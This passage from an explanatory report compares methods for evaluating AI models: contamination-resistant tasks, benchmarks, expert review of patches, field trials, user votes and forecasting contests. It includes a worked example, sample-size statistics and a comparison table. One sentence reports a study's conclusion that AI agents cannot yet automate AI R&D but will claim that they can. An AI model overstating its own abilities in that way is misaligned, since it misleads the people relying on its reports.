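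Researchers can get similar protection from leaks by basing a test on a discovery too recent for the models to have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had just published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique had produced. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

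Unlike a contest question, this task has a known solution, so researchers can score an attempt immediately. But the solution will no longer be hidden from new models once developers train them on text that includes the human paper. Researchers will then need another discovery, and nobody can guarantee that it will be equally hard.

### When two methods disagree

A disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong. In the same month that Epoch's reviewers put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GDPx, their benchmark, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They also described Astra as bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because a law firm and a research group need different things from a model.

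The software around a model can also greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. If a benchmark used the first setup and a field trial used the second, people might blame the benchmark's tasks for a difference that came from the software. A disagreement between the two methods counts as evidence against either one only if both use the same setup.

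When the setups match and both methods are meant to measure the same thing, evaluators can use the more labor-intensive method to correct the results of the easier one. In an invented example, agent A passes a coding benchmark's tests on 70% of tasks and agent B on 65%. Maintainers review a random sample of the passing patches and accept half of A's and 60% of B's. A therefore produces acceptable patches for about 35% of tasks and B for 39%, leaving aside any good patches that failed the tests. A team that reviewed only A's patches and applied the same acceptance rate to B would estimate 32.5% for B and choose the wrong agent. GPT-5's low standing with METR's maintainers shows that models do differ in this way.

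Comparing agents with similar scores takes many expert reviews. With 100 reviews per agent, the standard error of the difference between 35% and 39% is almost 5 points, larger than the difference itself. The team would need more than 500 reviews of each agent to reduce it to 2 points. An affordable number of expert reviews can reveal a 24-point gap between how often code passes the tests and how often it is fit to merge, but it can't reliably rank agents that are next to each other on a leaderboard.

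Checking whether a repair has improved a benchmark takes much less work. Suppose a team runs the old and the repaired tests on 1,000 patches, and they give different verdicts on 60. Experts need to review only those 60, because both versions gave the same verdict on the other 940. If the experts agree with the repaired tests on 45 patches and with the old tests on 15, the repaired tests match expert judgement on 30 more of the 1,000 patches. Repeating this after every round of revision would show the team whether the tests were getting closer to what maintainers want, and not only whether reviewers were finding fewer faults.

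This method can't reveal faults that both versions share, such as giving credit to patches that work but no maintainer would merge. To find those, the team needs a random sample of all the patches. It also needs an occasional field trial to find out whether the patches maintainers accept save anyone time.

The table compares the methods as researchers have used them so far.

| Method | Closeness to the outcome of interest | Sample size | Cost | Repeatability | Resistance to contamination |
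|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised benchmark | Often distant, because tasks must be easy to grade | Dozens to thousands of tasks | Usually low per answer, but $19,000–26,000 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Good if the model, software and version stay the same | Weak for public tasks, better for secret ones |
| Expert review | Close for the quality of finished work | 296 patches in METR's study | Hours of skilled work | Moderate, since METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches their projects had merged | Depends on the tasks, which were public in METR's study |
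| Open-world evaluation | Close for whether an agent can do something at all | Usually one or a few runs | About $1,000 for the app, plus expert time | Poor | Fairly good, though agents may find similar cases online |
| Field trial | Closest for the effect on people's work | 16 programmers and 246 tasks in METR's first trial | High, and results take months | Poor, because tools and volunteers change | Strong, because the work is new |
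| User votes | Close for what people like in a short chat | More than a million votes | Low per vote, but needs a popular site | Good for rankings, though voters' standards shift | Moderate, since developers can train on similar questions |
| Forecasting contest | Direct for forecasting, distant for other work | One season's questions | Low for bots, higher with professionals, and results take months | Each question works only once | Very strong, because no answer exists yet |
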